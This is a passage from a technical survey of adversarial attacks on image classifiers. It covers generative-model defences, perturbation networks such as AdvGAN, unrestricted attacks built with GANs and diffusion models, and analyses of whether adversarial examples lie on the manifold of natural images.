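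| 8.4 | Most that the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 in Defense-GAN's original tests can allow |

A budget of 4.0 is large by the standards of MNIST research, at 2.8 times the mean change that fools an undefended classifier. A search over latent codes also tends to move one digit towards the shape of another, and at this distance some of the attacked images may be hard for a person to read. Those images would not count as adversarial examples under the usual definition. Neither paper reports a test with human readers.

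Athalye and colleagues describe 0.0051 as the maximum distortion among their successful attacks, but Jalal and colleagues describe it as the average distortion of those attacks and say that they used it as their own maximum. If it was the maximum, both groups had the same budget, but if it was the average, some of the BPDA attacks used larger changes than Jalal and colleagues allowed themselves. Either way, the drop from 55% to 3% came from a better search rather than a larger budget.

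The refutation of Defense-GAN's claims also holds. An attack limited to perturbations of length 4.0 reduces its accuracy to 3%. This directly contradicts Samangouei and colleagues, who reported high accuracy under FGSM perturbations that could be up to twice as long and under a Carlini-Wagner attack with no limit on length.

Defense-GAN's accuracy could be well above 3% at a budget of 1.5, because robust accuracy can only rise as the budget shrinks. Neither paper measured it there with the stronger attack. The 1.46-fold increase for a perfect projector suggests that the defence helps somewhat at small distances. The results can't be used to rank Defense-GAN against adversarial training, because Jalal and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks only up to a budget of 2.5.

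## Generative models that produce adversarial images

Attackers can also use generative models against classifiers that have no generative defence. They can train a network once to output a small perturbation for any image, or use a generative model to synthesise a new image that the classifier mislabels. A perturbation network can keep its changes within the usual distance budgets, but a synthesised image has no original to stay close to, so someone has to check that it shows what the attacker intended.

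### Networks that output a perturbation

PGD starts a new search for every image and needs the classifier's gradients each time. A perturbation network replaces that search with a single forward pass. To train it, the attacker adds its outputs to a large set of images, runs the target classifier on the results, and uses the classifier's gradients to update the perturbation network while keeping the classifier's weights fixed. After training, the attacker can generate perturbations without access to the classifier.

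Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a separate network for each target class $t$ by minimising

$$\beta\, L_2\big(g(x),\, x\big) + L_2\big(f(g(x)),\, r(f(x), t)\big).$$

Here $g(x)$ is the altered image, $f(x)$ is the classifier's list of class probabilities, and $L_2$ is a Euclidean loss. The function $r$ sets the probability of class $t$ to 1.5 times the largest one, then rescales the list to sum to 1. If the classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the attacker wants the third, the target probabilities are 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50. The other classes keep their order, so a small change to the image should be enough.

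The weight $\beta$ discourages large changes but doesn't prevent them. On MNIST, one design fooled its target on 66.6% of images with the largest weight and 91.4% with the smallest, and the digits resembled the originals less as the success rate rose.

The altered images also transferred badly to other classifiers. A network that succeeded on 82.5% of images against its own target succeeded on 7.7% to 28.9% against four other MNIST classifiers. The rate was 15.7% against the one that differed from the target only in its starting weights. Training against three classifiers at once raised success on the two remaining ones from 15.7% and 28.9% to 34.7% and 64.1%.

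Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, kept each perturbation within a fixed budget $\varepsilon$ by multiplying the network's raw output $f_\Theta(x)$ by $\min(1, \varepsilon/\|f_\Theta(x)\|_p)$. They attacked undefended ImageNet classifiers and measured the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 10 levels out of 255, the rate was 80.8% for VGG-16, 84.1% for VGG-19 and 98.3% for Inception-v3. At 7 levels, the rates were 66.9%, 68.4% and 85.3%. RobustBench uses a budget of 4 levels for ImageNet.

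They also trained networks to produce a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. When each pixel could change by at most 10 levels, this pattern fooled VGG-16 on 83.7% of images, compared with 80.8% for perturbations tailored to each image. A network that tailors perturbations could match the universal result by ignoring its input and producing the same pattern every time, so its training must not have found the best perturbations available.

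A perturbation network cannot be a stronger attack than an ideal search with the same perturbation budget, because the search covers every perturbation the network could output. The network's main benefit to the attacker is speed. Poursaeed and colleagues reported 0.28 milliseconds per image on one graphics card.

### AdvGAN and its discriminator

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a discriminator. Their generator takes an image $x$ instead of a latent code and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$. For a target class $t$, the method, called AdvGAN, combines three losses:

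$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x\, \ell_f\big(x + G(x),\, t\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1 - D(x + G(x))\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0,\, \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big).$$

The generator minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$, while the discriminator $D$ maximises it. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ falls as the classifier $f$'s prediction moves towards the wrong class $t$. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$ is zero until the perturbation's length exceeds $c$, and then grows.

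The discriminator learns to separate perturbed images from real images of the original class, which pushes the generator towards changes that look natural for that class. On MNIST, for instance, the perturbations partly highlighted the existing strokes. Xiao and colleagues used a Carlini-Wagner loss for the first term and a least-squares version of the GAN loss. They tested all attacks within $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

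With all three losses, AdvGAN succeeded on 98.3% of MNIST images. Removing the discriminator reduced the rate to 91.1%, and replacing the hinge with a plain penalty on length lowered it further, to 86.2%. The discriminator's benefit is odd because its loss rewards realism, not misclassification. Poursaeed and colleagues got worse results when they added a discriminator loss while training universal perturbations for ImageNet. These experiments differ in too many ways to tell when a discriminator helps.

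Xiao and colleagues tested whether their adversarial images looked realistic to people. They perturbed 100 ImageNet-sized photographs by at most 0.01 per value, or about 2.5 levels out of 255, and fooled Inception-v3 on all of them. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw each photograph beside its perturbed version for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the perturbed version 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. But people would probably miss most perturbations this small, whether or not a discriminator was used to make them.

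### White-box and transfer results for AdvGAN

AdvGAN requires white-box access to the target classifier only during training, a setting that Xiao and colleagues call semi-white-box. In this setting, it succeeded on 99.3% of CIFAR-10 images against an undefended Wide ResNet. Excluding the time needed to train the generator, it produced 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and over three hours for an optimisation-based attack.

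For the black-box setting, they queried the target and trained a local copy to imitate its outputs, then trained the generator against the copy. A static copy learns only from clean images. A dynamic copy also learns from the target's answers to the generator's latest images, and the two networks train in turn. The success rates were:

| Undefended target | Dataset | Static copy | Dynamic copy |
|---|---|---|---|
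| Model A | MNIST | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| Model B | MNIST | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| Model C | MNIST | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The local copy had the same architecture as model C, which probably explains why the static copy worked so well there. For the other targets, a copy that is accurate on clean images can still behave quite differently on attacked ones.

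Success rates against adversarially trained classifiers were much lower. Xiao and colleagues built attacks on ordinary classifiers and tested them on adversarially trained versions, without any knowledge of the defence. These are transfer results, although the paper groups some of them under the semi-white-box setting. Success rates ranged from 5.6% to 18.7% on MNIST and from 13.9% to 29.5% on CIFAR-10. AdvGAN beat both FGSM and the optimisation-based attack in 14 of 15 comparisons. Some of the CIFAR-10 successes may be ordinary errors, since the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues mislabelled 12.7% of images without any attack.

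Xiao and colleagues also directly attacked the adversarially trained MNIST network that Mądry's group had released as a public challenge. AdvGAN lowered the network's accuracy to 88.93%, somewhat further than PGD (93.66%) or the optimisation-based attack (91.69%), but it still failed on almost nine images in ten. Its black-box version lowered accuracy to 92.76%, the best black-box result submitted at the time, and *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) still described it as the best. *AdvGAN++* (2019) reports higher success rates with a generator that receives a classifier's internal features.

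### Searching latent space for natural changes

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, wanted changes that a person might recognise as natural, such as a thicker stroke in a digit. They trained a Wasserstein GAN with generator $G$, and then an inverter $I$ that maps an image to a latent code. For an image $x$, they look for the nearest code whose image gets a different answer:

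$$z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x).$$

The search draws 5,000 random codes close to $I(x)$, generates their images and queries the classifier. If no prediction changes, it widens the range slightly and draws again. The method uses no gradients, so it also works on classifiers such as random forests. Athalye and colleagues later searched latent codes to attack Defense-GAN, but they penalised pixel distance, which Zhao and colleagues do not restrict.

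The condition in this formula only requires the classifier's answer to change, and the new answer can be correct for the altered image. In one experiment, the classifier distinguished churches from towers in photographs with only 71.3% accuracy. To change its answer from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or replaced a tree with a tower, and answering "tower" when a tower has been added is not clearly a mistake.

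The distance to $z^*$ may still be useful for comparing classifiers. Zhao and colleagues found that a small random forest with 90.45% accuracy on MNIST changed its predictions after smaller alterations than LeNet, a convolutional network with 98.71% accuracy. They interpret this as a difference in robustness.

### Unrestricted adversarial examples

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song et al., 2018) introduced an attack that generates images from scratch instead of altering existing ones. The paper defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image for which the classifier's label $f(x)$ differs from the human label $o(x)$. This definition is broader than the usual one because the image doesn't have to be an altered version of another. It includes ordinary test errors, so every imperfect classifier has unrestricted adversarial examples,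 and the attack's contribution is to find them on demand.

Their generator $g(z, y)$ takes a latent code and a class label, so the attacker can ask for a picture of a particular digit. It comes from an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), which trains a classifier $c$ alongside the generator to recognise the classes of real and generated images. To get an image that people label $y_s$ and the target classifier labels $y_t$, the attacker changes $z$ to minimise $\mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_2$, where

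$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f\big(y_t \mid g(z, y_s)\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log c\big(y_s \mid g(z, y_s)\big).$$

The first term favours images for which the target classifier gives the wrong answer. The second keeps the code, a list of $m$ numbers, near a random starting point $z^0$, so that different starts give different images. The third favours images that the auxiliary classifier still assigns to the intended class. That classifier is also a neural network, so the search could fool it along with the target. Song and colleagues assume that the two classifiers make largely unrelated errors, and have people do the final check.

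Song and colleagues had five workers label each image, with a button for pictures that showed no valid class, and took the majority label as the true one. On ordinary MNIST images, 99.6% of the majority labels were correct. Because they relied on these labels, they avoided CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, whose classes are more ambiguous, and used handwritten digits, house numbers and CelebA faces classified as male or female.

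Against adversarially trained classifiers, the targeted attack gave these results:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Success of PGD | Success of latent search | Latent search plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (Mądry network) | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The last column gives results with a small learned perturbation added to the generated image, of at most 0.3 per value on MNIST and 0.03 on the other datasets. Song and colleagues warn that the PGD column is only a reference, because PGD had to stay close to a real image and could target any wrong class.

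The images transferred only moderately to other classifiers. Song and colleagues tested other classifiers on the generated digits that had fooled the Mądry network and whose labels people had confirmed. A network with the same architecture but no adversarial training labelled 95.1% of them correctly, and an ordinary ResNet labelled 92.7% correctly. Most of the failures that the search finds without noise are therefore specific to the classifier under attack. With added noise, accuracy fell to 78.3% and 73.8%, so the bounded perturbation accounted for much of the transfer in that version.

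Song and colleagues' GAN is also fixed before the attack begins. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) shows that standard adversarial training quickly defends a classifier against their search. The paper instead trains the generator against the target classifier, and the same adversarial training failed to stop this attack. Its success rate of 80% is roughly comparable to the 88.8% Song and colleagues reported in one of their tests.

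### What a certificate covers

Song and colleagues tested two certified classifiers on MNIST. The first was guaranteed to misclassify at most 5.8% of images under any perturbation with $\|\delta\|_\infty \leq 0.1$, and the second at most 35.0%. For each classifier, they generated 1,000 images of each digit that fooled it. People confirmed the intended digit in 88.8% of the images for the first classifier and 86.6% for the second.

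These results are consistent with the guarantees, as Song and colleagues note. A certificate covers a small box around one image. Moving a handwritten stroke sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, which is an $\ell_\infty$ change of 1.0, ten times the certified radius. Two people's sevens usually differ by at least that much, so a new seven usually lies outside the box around any existing one. The certificate also guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same within the box, not that it is correct. If the classifier confidently mislabels a generated seven, a certificate around that image would guarantee the same wrong answer for every image in the box.

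The 5.8% and 88.8% figures also measure different things. The 5.8% is a limit on the share of a fixed set of images that an attacker could alter successfully. The 88.8% is the share of generated images, all of which had already fooled the classifier, that people accepted as the intended digit. It doesn't measure how often the search failed to find an image that fooled the classifier. Acceptance also varied by digit. People accepted only 57.3% of the images meant to be a 1, but at least 81.4% of those for every other digit.

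An attacker who makes a small perturbation to an image can usually assume that its true label stays the same. This assumption isn't safe for a synthesised image, and selecting images where the classifier disagrees with the intended label makes the problem worse. Suppose a generator draws the wrong class in 6% of its images. The classifier labels all of these as a person would, but mislabels 2% of the images that the generator drew correctly. It then disagrees with the intended label on about 7.9% of all images, and roughly three quarters of those disagreements are the generator's mistakes. Without human labels, an experimenter would count them all as successful attacks.

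### Guiding a diffusion model towards errors

Diffusion models produce better images than the GANs of 2018, and an attacker can steer them while they remove noise. Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, call their method ScoreAG. It can synthesise an image from nothing or alter an existing one. Both versions start from the rule that

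$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t \mid c) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(c \mid x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy image at time $t$ and $c$ is a condition that the finished image should meet. The first term on the right is the score, which the diffusion model already estimates. The second steers the image towards the condition. For an attack, the diffusion model draws the true class $y^*$, and the condition is that the classifier answers with a wrong class $\tilde y$. Each denoising step works as follows:

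1. Use the diffusion model to estimate the score for class $y^*$ and the clean image $\hat x_0$ that $x_t$ would become.
2. Run the classifier on $\hat x_0$ and compute the gradient that makes $\tilde y$ more probable, multiplied by a strength $s_y$.
3. When altering a real image $x^*$, also compute the gradient that reduces $\|x^* - \hat x_0\|_2^2$, multiplied by a strength $s_x$.
4. Add these gradients to the score and take the step.

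Predicting the clean image $\hat x_0$ lets the attacker use an ordinary classifier, which might perform badly on noisy images. In one ImageNet example, ScoreAG removed a small fish beside a tiger shark, and the classifier's prediction changed to hammerhead. Pixel values changed by up to 188 levels out of 255, far more than any standard perturbation budget allows, but the picture still showed a tiger shark.

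When ScoreAG synthesises CIFAR-10 images, attack strength trades off against image quality. With the attack strength $s_y$ set to 0, the classifier is about as accurate as on real images. At $s_y = 0.125$, its accuracy has already dropped substantially, while the Fréchet inception distance (FID) stays low. FID compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. At $s_y = 1$, accuracy drops below random guessing, but the images visibly deteriorate.

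When it alters real images, ScoreAG left an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with 0% accuracy. A strong bounded attack did the same, so image quality is the more useful comparison. Kollovieh and colleagues measured it with LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal features that follows human judgements of similarity better than pixel distance does. Lower values mean more similar images:

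| Attack | Limit | Accuracy left | LPIPS (paper's scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-T | $\ell_\infty \leq 8/255$ | 0.00% | 12.17 |
| APGD-T | $\ell_2 \leq 0.5$ | 0.11% | 2.51 |
| DiffAttack | none | 14.40% | 637.89 |
| ScoreAG | none | 0.00% | 4.39 |
| ScoreAG guided by LPIPS | none | 0.00% | 0.63 |

APGD-T is a version of AutoAttack's self-tuning PGD that targets specific wrong classes. DiffAttack is an earlier attack that uses only the last few denoising steps of a latent diffusion model. The LPIPS-guided version of ScoreAG is evaluated on the same measure it optimises, which partly explains its low value. On TinyImageNet, a set of small ImageNet photographs, plain ScoreAG scored 109.11, worse than the $\ell_\infty$ attack's 65.64.

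For a more direct check, 60 people labelled 200 CIFAR-10 images, and the majority vote decided each label:

| Images (50 of each) | Classifier correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 98% | 100% |
| Synthetic, no attack | 94% | 94% |
| Real, altered by ScoreAG | 2% | 94% |
| Synthetic, attacked by ScoreAG | 0% | 70% |

The attacked synthetic images included only those the classifier got wrong, but people disagreed with the intended label in 30% of cases, so only 70% are confirmed adversarial examples. People agreed with the labels of the altered real images much more often. However, the average $\ell_2$ change in these 50 images was 0.68, and a larger test at the same settings gives a median of 1.12, so they may have been altered less than usual. Kollovieh and colleagues add that none of the earlier unrestricted attacks they compared against came with a human study.

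ScoreAG can also clean attacked images, but Kollovieh and colleagues tested that use only against attackers who did not know about the cleaning step.

### Are unrestricted attacks stronger?

An attack with no distance limit will often succeed where a bounded one fails, possibly just because it has no limit. Song and colleagues raised PGD's distance limit to 0.31 against one certified classifier and 0.2 against the other, and it succeeded on 86.0% and 83.5% of images, close to the rates for their own attack. When asked to pick the artificial image from a pair, people identified the PGD images 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, and the generated ones 76.8% and 78.2% of the time. At similar success rates, the generated images were harder to spot, although people still did much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

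Kollovieh and colleagues claim a considerably higher success rate than PGD-based attacks against adversarially trained classifiers. They tested networks published in 2023 by Cui, Wang and Peng and their respective colleagues. These had trained for the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Under APGD-T, 8/255 | Under ScoreAG, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui, WRN-28-10 | 92.16% | 68.43% | 47.69% |
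| Wang, WRN-28-10 | 92.44% | 68.04% | 45.33% |
| Wang, WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 71.42% | 41.52% |
| Peng, RaWRN-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.82% | 38.87% |

The drop of 21 to 33 points reflects both a larger set of permitted images and a different way of searching it. Separating their effects would require running the bounded attack at the distances ScoreAG used. ScoreAG also increases $s_y$ when an attack fails, so a more robust classifier may be tested on more heavily altered images. The human study used fixed settings, so its 94% may not apply to these images.

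The four networks rank in nearly opposite orders under the two attacks. The two larger networks did best under the bounded attack and worst under ScoreAG. Four networks are too few to establish a pattern, but in this sample a better score at 8/255 did not mean better resistance to images outside that bound.

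## Whether adversarial examples lie among natural images

Projection defences are based on the assumption that an attack moves an image off the manifold of natural images. These defences have been broken, but that does not refute the assumption, because a defence can also fail if its generator or search is poor. Experiments suggest that the assumption is mostly right for ordinary bounded attacks. But classifiers also make mistakes on the manifold, and a generative model's likelihood does not reliably indicate which images lie near the manifold.

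### Attacked images under PixelCNN

Song and colleagues based PixelDefend on the finding that attacked CIFAR-10 images have low likelihood under PixelCNN. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension,

$$\mathrm{BPD}(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{3072},$$

so lower values mean more probable images. Clean test images average 3.0, and one extra bit per dimension makes an image $2^{3072}$ times less probable.

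To test a single image, they counted the training images that were no more probable than it. If $T$ of the $N$ training images meet this condition, the p-value is $(T+1)/(N+1)$. An image that is more probable than only 499 of the 50,000 training images gets a p-value of about 0.01. The p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. Those of attacked images were not, although they came closer to an even spread for attacks that make small changes, such as Carlini-Wagner.

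Random noise complicates this evidence. When Song and colleagues added noise of up to 8 levels to the 10,000 test images, 9,874 of them scored above 4.5 bits per dimension, compared with 175 of the clean ones. Yet their classifier's accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 87.3%, so low likelihood doesn't by itself cause errors. They credit the design of neural networks for this resistance to noise, since the data don't guarantee it. As an illustration, they described a classifier that answers at random whenever an image scores 4.5 or more, which would be about 90.6% accurate on clean images and 11.0% on noisy ones.

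The attacks in these tests were also designed without taking PixelCNN into account, and the BPDA attack by Athalye and colleagues fooled the classifier even after the images had been cleaned. Low likelihood is therefore typical of adversarial examples made without regard to the generative model, but it isn't necessary for an image to be adversarial.

### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether likelihood can identify images unlike the training data. Their main model was Glow, a flow. A flow is an invertible network $f$ that maps each image to a latent code of the same size, which gives an exact density:

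$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

They trained Glow on one dataset and measured its average bits per dimension on another:

| Training data | Test images from the same dataset | Images from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |

Glow trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned a higher probability to images of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The gap was 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits for a whole image. Images of a single colour were more probable still, at 0.589 bits per dimension (lower means more probable). PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same pattern, and averaging five Glow models did not remove it. Glow trained on house numbers did not assign a higher probability to CIFAR-10 than to house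 numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by variance. Suppose two datasets $p^*$ and $q$ have the same average image. Expanding the log-likelihood around that average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2 \log p\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\},$$

where $\Sigma$ is a dataset's covariance. House numbers vary less than CIFAR-10 photographs, and for a simplified version of Glow the relevant curvature is negative, so the right-hand side is positive. Shifting pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both datasets, as this account predicts.

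A model can give an image high density and still almost never generate it. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at zero, but nearly all its samples have a length close to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$, because there is so little volume near zero. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) proposes that simpler datasets lie in regions of low intrinsic dimension, which hold little probability despite their high density. A detector that combined likelihood with an estimate of this dimension clearly outperformed likelihood alone.

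These results are compatible with PixelDefend's. Song and colleagues compared images with perturbed copies of themselves, and a perturbation lowers an image's likelihood by making each pixel harder to predict from its neighbours. Nalisnick and colleagues compared images with different content and found that the smoother ones had higher likelihoods. They suspect that the models capture low-level statistics more than meaning. If so, the drop in likelihood under attack reflects the perturbation's unusual fine texture, and an attacked photograph of a plain sky could still have a higher likelihood than a clean photograph of a forest.

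### Measuring the distance to a manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured distance to a manifold instead of using likelihood. They built a dataset called FONTS, in which a program draws the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, then shifts, shears, scales and rotates them. The program is differentiable, so the manifold is known exactly. For EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, they approximated the manifold by training a separate VAE-GAN (a VAE combined with a GAN's discriminator) for each class.

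They then compared two attacks. The regular attack was PGD on the pixels, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. The on-manifold attack changed the latent code $z$ of an image with label $y$:

$$\max_{\zeta}\; L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z + \zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \leq 0.3,$$

where $\mathrm{dec}$ is the known program or the learned decoder for that class.

On FONTS, the closest point on the manifold to a regular adversarial example was almost always the original image, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. For EMNIST, Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold around each image by the flat surface through its 50 nearest neighbours, and got a similar result.

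The right angle doesn't show that regular attacks are biased towards directions perpendicular to the manifold, because almost any perturbation that isn't biased towards the manifold will look perpendicular to it. As in the linear example for Defense-GAN, random noise lies mostly outside a low-dimensional manifold. When the manifold has 50 dimensions and the image space has 784, about 97% of the noise's length is perpendicular to the manifold. The experiment does support the claim that regular attacks leave the manifold.

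*GeoDetect* (2026) reports a similar pattern in CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. Attacks shifted image representations towards directions that clean images rarely use.

Networks may make errors so close to the manifold because the regions they assign to each class are so large. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network was over 90% confident in a chosen class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. If a class's region fills nearly the whole space, every image should be close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust.

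The starting points may account for part of the 3,060, because the search starts from noise, which already varies in every dimension. Salvatore and colleagues also calculated distances in a toy model where the region is an ellipsoid. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rose. But $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$ is still about four times the longest perturbation that the 8/255 budget allows, so high dimension alone doesn't explain how close adversarial examples are.

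### On-manifold errors and test accuracy

The on-manifold attack also succeeded, although Stutz and colleagues found it much harder to carry out than the regular attack. It rotated letters or removed the tail of a handwritten 8, while the regular attack added what looked like noise. A learned decoder sometimes produced an irregular letter that may not belong to the true manifold.

They trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images to see how each kind of robustness relates to ordinary accuracy. As more data reduced the test error, the on-manifold attack succeeded less often. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the learned manifold was less accurate. The regular attack's success rate barely changed with test error, except for adversarially trained networks.

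Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation. On this view, on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary test errors found by deliberate search. Training on them reduced test error on FONTS, especially when there were few training images, but the benefit nearly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST with the learned decoder. Regular adversarial training on FONTS needed about 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normal training, which they attribute to the model also having to learn noise patterns outside the manifold.

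If this is right, a perfect projection would remove many of the errors that regular attacks exploit, but the classifier would still make errors on the manifold.

### A limit for smooth generators

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves that on-manifold robustness has a limit if images come from a smooth generator. Suppose a generator $g$ turns a latent code $z$, drawn from the standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, into an image $g(z)$. A classifier $f$ sorts these images into two equally likely classes. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the sets of codes whose images $f$ puts in the first and second class, and let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$.

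The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a set of codes has probability $\Phi(a)$, then the codes within distance $t$ of that set, including the set itself, have probability at least $\Phi(a + t)$. The limit follows in four steps:

1. $B_2$ has probability $1/2 = \Phi(0)$, so $a = 0$.
2. The codes within distance $t$ of $B_2$ therefore have probability at least $\Phi(t)$.
3. $B_2$ itself accounts for $1/2$ of this, so codes in $B_1$ within distance $t$ of $B_2$ have probability at least $\Phi(t) - 1/2$.
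4. The same holds with the classes swapped, and adding the two gives at least $2\Phi(t) - 1$.

For $t = 2$, at least 95.4% of codes ($2 \times 0.9772 - 1 \approx 95.4\%$) lie within distance 2 of a code that gets the other label. If $g$ is $L$-Lipschitz, the images of the two codes are at most $2L$ apart.

The limit is exact when the label depends only on the sign of the first number in the code, $z_1$. A code's distance to the other class is then $|z_1|$, which is less than 2 for 95.4% of codes because $z_1$ follows a standard normal distribution. Any other equal split puts at least as many codes near the boundary. With ten equally likely classes, the share within distance 2 rises to 99.5%.

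A code in 100 dimensions has a typical length of $\sqrt{100} = 10$, so a distance of 2 is a fifth of the typical length. In 10,000 dimensions the typical length is 100, and the same distance is a fiftieth of it. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that every classifier is vulnerable to small perturbations when the latent space has many dimensions and $L$ is small. Under these conditions, two accurate classifiers would also share many adversarial examples, which may help explain why attacks transfer between classifiers.

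The limit also applies to attackers who may leave the generator's range, since they have more options. Fawzi and colleagues show how much a perfect projection can restrict those extra options. Suppose a defence replaces an attacked image $x'$ with the nearest generated image $g(z^*)$. This is at least as close to $x'$ as the original $g(z)$ is, so

$$\|g(z) - g(z^*)\| \leq \|g(z) - x'\| + \|x' - g(z^*)\| \leq 2\|g(z) - x'\|.$$

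An attack that leaves the generator's range must therefore be at least half as long as the shortest attack within it. This bound gives a perfect version of Defense-GAN a theoretical basis, but only for images the generator can reproduce exactly.

### How far real classifiers are from the limit

Fawzi and colleagues estimated the limit for CIFAR-10 with a convolutional GAN that had 100-dimensional codes. They then measured how large a perturbation changes the answer for a quarter of images, as a share of the average image's length:

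| Classifier | Within the generator's range | In any direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.0048 | 0.00023 | 21 |
| Wide ResNet | 0.0059 | 0.00020 | 30 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.0083 | 0.0020 | 4 |
| Limit for any classifier | 0.10 | 0.10 | – |

For the two ordinary networks, adversarial examples were 20 to 30 times closer when the search could leave the generator's range. Adversarial training multiplied the distance to adversarial examples by 10 when the search was unrestricted, but by only 1.4 when it stayed within the range. This fits the conjecture that regular attacks mainly exploit errors off the manifold. The gap between the two searches may be overstated, because searching within the range is harder and may miss the closest examples. On SVHN the gap was much smaller, about 8 times for a simple network and 2 times for a large one.

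All three classifiers were far less robust than the limit allows, so the theorem does not explain their weakness. The limit is also only an estimate, because it depends on a gradient search over 100 sampled codes to find how much the generator's output can change. If the search missed the largest changes, the calculated limit is stricter than the true one.

### The assumptions

The theorem relies on a connected latent space, so the codes for cats and the codes for trucks must meet somewhere, and a smooth generator produces intermediate images there. Natural photographs may include no such intermediates.

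A generator can make images between classes rare only if its output changes very quickly, which means $L$ must be large. Suppose two equally likely classes are at least a distance $s$ apart in image space. The same inequality implies that at least $2\Phi(s/2L) - 1$ of the generated images fall in the gap between them. Keeping this fraction below 1% requires $L$ to be at least about $40s$. At that value, the theorem guarantees an image of the other class only within $2L$, or about $80s$, which is too far to imply that a small perturbation can change the class.

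*Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that such generators need a large $L$ to fit well-separated groups of images. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (2022) notes that deep networks can have large Lipschitz constants unless training restricts them. A good generator of distinct classes may therefore have too large an $L$ for the theorem to be informative.

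The theorem also counts every change in the classifier's answer, including correct ones. A perfect classifier has to switch from 3 to 8 somewhere, and an image near that boundary may have no clear label. Fawzi and colleagues accept that their argument applies to human vision too, and reason that if people resist small perturbations, then natural images do not come from a very smooth generator with many latent dimensions. In a related example, *NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards the boundary between two classes, and the resulting adversarial images cluster between those classes in a classifier's feature space.

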